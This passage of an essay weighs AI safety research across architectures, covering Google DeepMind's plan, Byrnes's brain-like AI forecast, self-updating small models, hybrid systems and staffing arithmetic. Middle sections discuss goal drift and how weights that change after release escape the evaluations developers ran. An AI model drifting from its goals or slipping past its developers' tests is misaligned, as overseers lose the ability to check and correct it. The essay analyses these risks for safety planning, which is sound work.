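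Google DeepMind gives the fullest argument for working on today's systems. It argues that highly capable AI may come soon and, if so, will most plausibly come from current methods, so it wants safeguards that it could put in place at any time. Its plan therefore leaves out slower foundational research. The company also argues that rival approaches must compete with the many engineers trained and the infrastructure built for the current one, and that companies have little reason to risk that investment while progress continues. It considers the counterargument that rising costs will make cheaper alternatives more attractive, but expects the current approach to keep the vast majority of research money.

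The company defines the current paradigm very broadly, as anything that uses growing amounts of computation and data for learning and search. Its two examples of a real departure are systems that hardly learn and computer emulations of human brains. By that definition, Mamba, Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and a spiking network trained on enormous amounts of text would all continue the paradigm. Someone can therefore expect the paradigm to continue and also expect the transformer to be replaced. The company concedes that it would have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach if the paradigm itself changed.

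The plan does not directly address goal drift, in which a system's goals change because it learns new concepts while in use, and this gap does depend on architecture. Part of the reason for the gap is that current architectures give up some capacity for long sequential reasoning in return for parallel training, so the reasoning that goal drift requires might not arise without significant architectural innovation. Recurrent layers that track long chains of updates better than transformers do are a small step toward such reasoning. People who monitor new architectures should therefore look for both lost safeguards and abilities that safety plans had assumed systems would lack.

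### Byrnes and brain-like AI

Byrnes disagrees with most of the field about *p*. He believes that the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, that this algorithm is more powerful than language models, and that someone will eventually work it out or reinvent it. He expects the result to be a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict the world and chooses actions that it expects to bring reward. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2025) makes two arguments for his subject. The "diplomatic" one is that nobody knows what form advanced AI will take, so different people should prepare for different forms. The "undiplomatic" one is that language models will probably never become advanced AI.

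He also expects very little warning. Once a brain-like system does anything impressive, he estimates that superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and no more than about two years. He argues that a system that imitates human text gains human knowledge quickly but has trouble going beyond it, while one that has to work its way up to human understanding has already done the hard part by the time anyone notices it. If he is right, safety research on a rival architecture has to be done while the rival still looks irrelevant.

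The historical count gives Byrnes little support, because every proposal that reached the frontier kept ordinary backpropagation. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs in technologies with large profit potential are rare, but he points to the brain as proof that an undiscovered algorithm exists, and to causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. The history of causal inference shows that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but not that intelligence depends on one.

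His work is still easier to defend than his forecast. For a sceptic who gives brain-like AI a 10% chance, *k* must exceed 9.5 to justify the work. With five people in the field against 500, even square-root returns give a *k* of 10. At a 5% chance, square-root returns would justify only one or two people in the field.

His research also depends less on architecture than the label "brain-like" suggests. He is trying to work out what reward function and training environment would produce an agent with good motives, either by shaping its desires directly or by imitating the innate drives behind human compassion. He considers both approaches seriously flawed. He thinks it makes little difference to this problem whether the agent's world model is a deep network or something else, so the work could be useful for several kinds of system. In 2026 he plans to work towards a solution or a proof that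 none exists.

### Small models that keep learning

A nearer worry is models that update themselves as they run. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, a researcher's forum post from July 2025, pointed to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and related work. It gave a 75% chance that by February 1, 2026 this research would produce a model with GPT-4's language ability and 10 to 100 times fewer weights, and it called for moving some safety resources to such models. A prediction market set up in response stood at 12% and then 9%.

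No model of that kind was known by the deadline. Commenters had given good reasons for doubt. A model with 27 million weights has room for very little knowledge of the world, and AlphaZero, at about the same size, mastered Go but was not a step towards general language ability. Commenters also noted that there were strong puzzle scores but no results in language or coding.

The forecast was wrong, but the safety question behind it is a good one. Developers currently train a model, test it and release it with fixed weights. If the weights keep changing after release, the model in use is no longer the one they tested. Developers would then have to keep repeating even behavioural evaluations, the methods that transfer most easily between architectures. Byrnes makes the same point about measuring capabilities, since a system that fails a test may later work out the answer. A transformer could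 also learn continuously, so this work would be useful even if the architecture stayed the same.

### Systems of mixed parts

Some researchers don't expect any rival architecture to take over. In one version of this view, advanced AI will combine perhaps five kinds of network layer with a few dozen ordinary algorithms and a dozen outside tools, such as proof checkers and physics simulators. Transformer layers would stay because of the investment in them and because they are very good at exact recall.

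Kimi K3 is already a hybrid, so part of its architecture has certainly changed, whereas the single-rival case assumes a 5% chance that everything changes. If 74% of a hybrid's layers are new and safety methods keep half their value on those layers, work on pure transformers keeps 1 − 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.63 of its value. That 37% loss is far larger than the 2.5% loss in the single-rival case. If methods keep 90% of their value on the new layers, which is more plausible for probes on the vectors that pass between layers, the figure is 0.93. Measuring how well methods carry over matters much more for hybrids than for distant rivals, and hybrids are also the easiest to test.

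Checking each component separately would not be enough. Google DeepMind notes that dangerous abilities might one day come from combining components that are each easy to copy. In that case, a safeguard built into one component would do little, because a bad actor could rebuild the component without the safeguard.

### Stated odds and actual effort

Byrnes estimated in 2025 that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance concentrate on language models. He had noticed earlier that some of them, when asked, give a 50% chance or more to something quite different from language models, yet plan as if that chance were zero. His charitable explanation is that the language-model scenario is more urgent and easier to work on.

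The model can be used to calculate how much easier work on language models would have to be to justify the current split. If someone gives brain-like AI half of that 50%, or 25%, the threshold is 3.5, while the actual ratio of staff is at least 100 to 1. With square-root returns, the split makes sense if work on language models has about three times as much leverage, which is easy to believe when one field has systems to test and the other has none. With logarithmic returns, it would need about 29 times as much. Forethought questions whether urgency alone can justify a factor that large, because work aimed at the earliest scenarios does not obviously do more good than work aimed at later ones.
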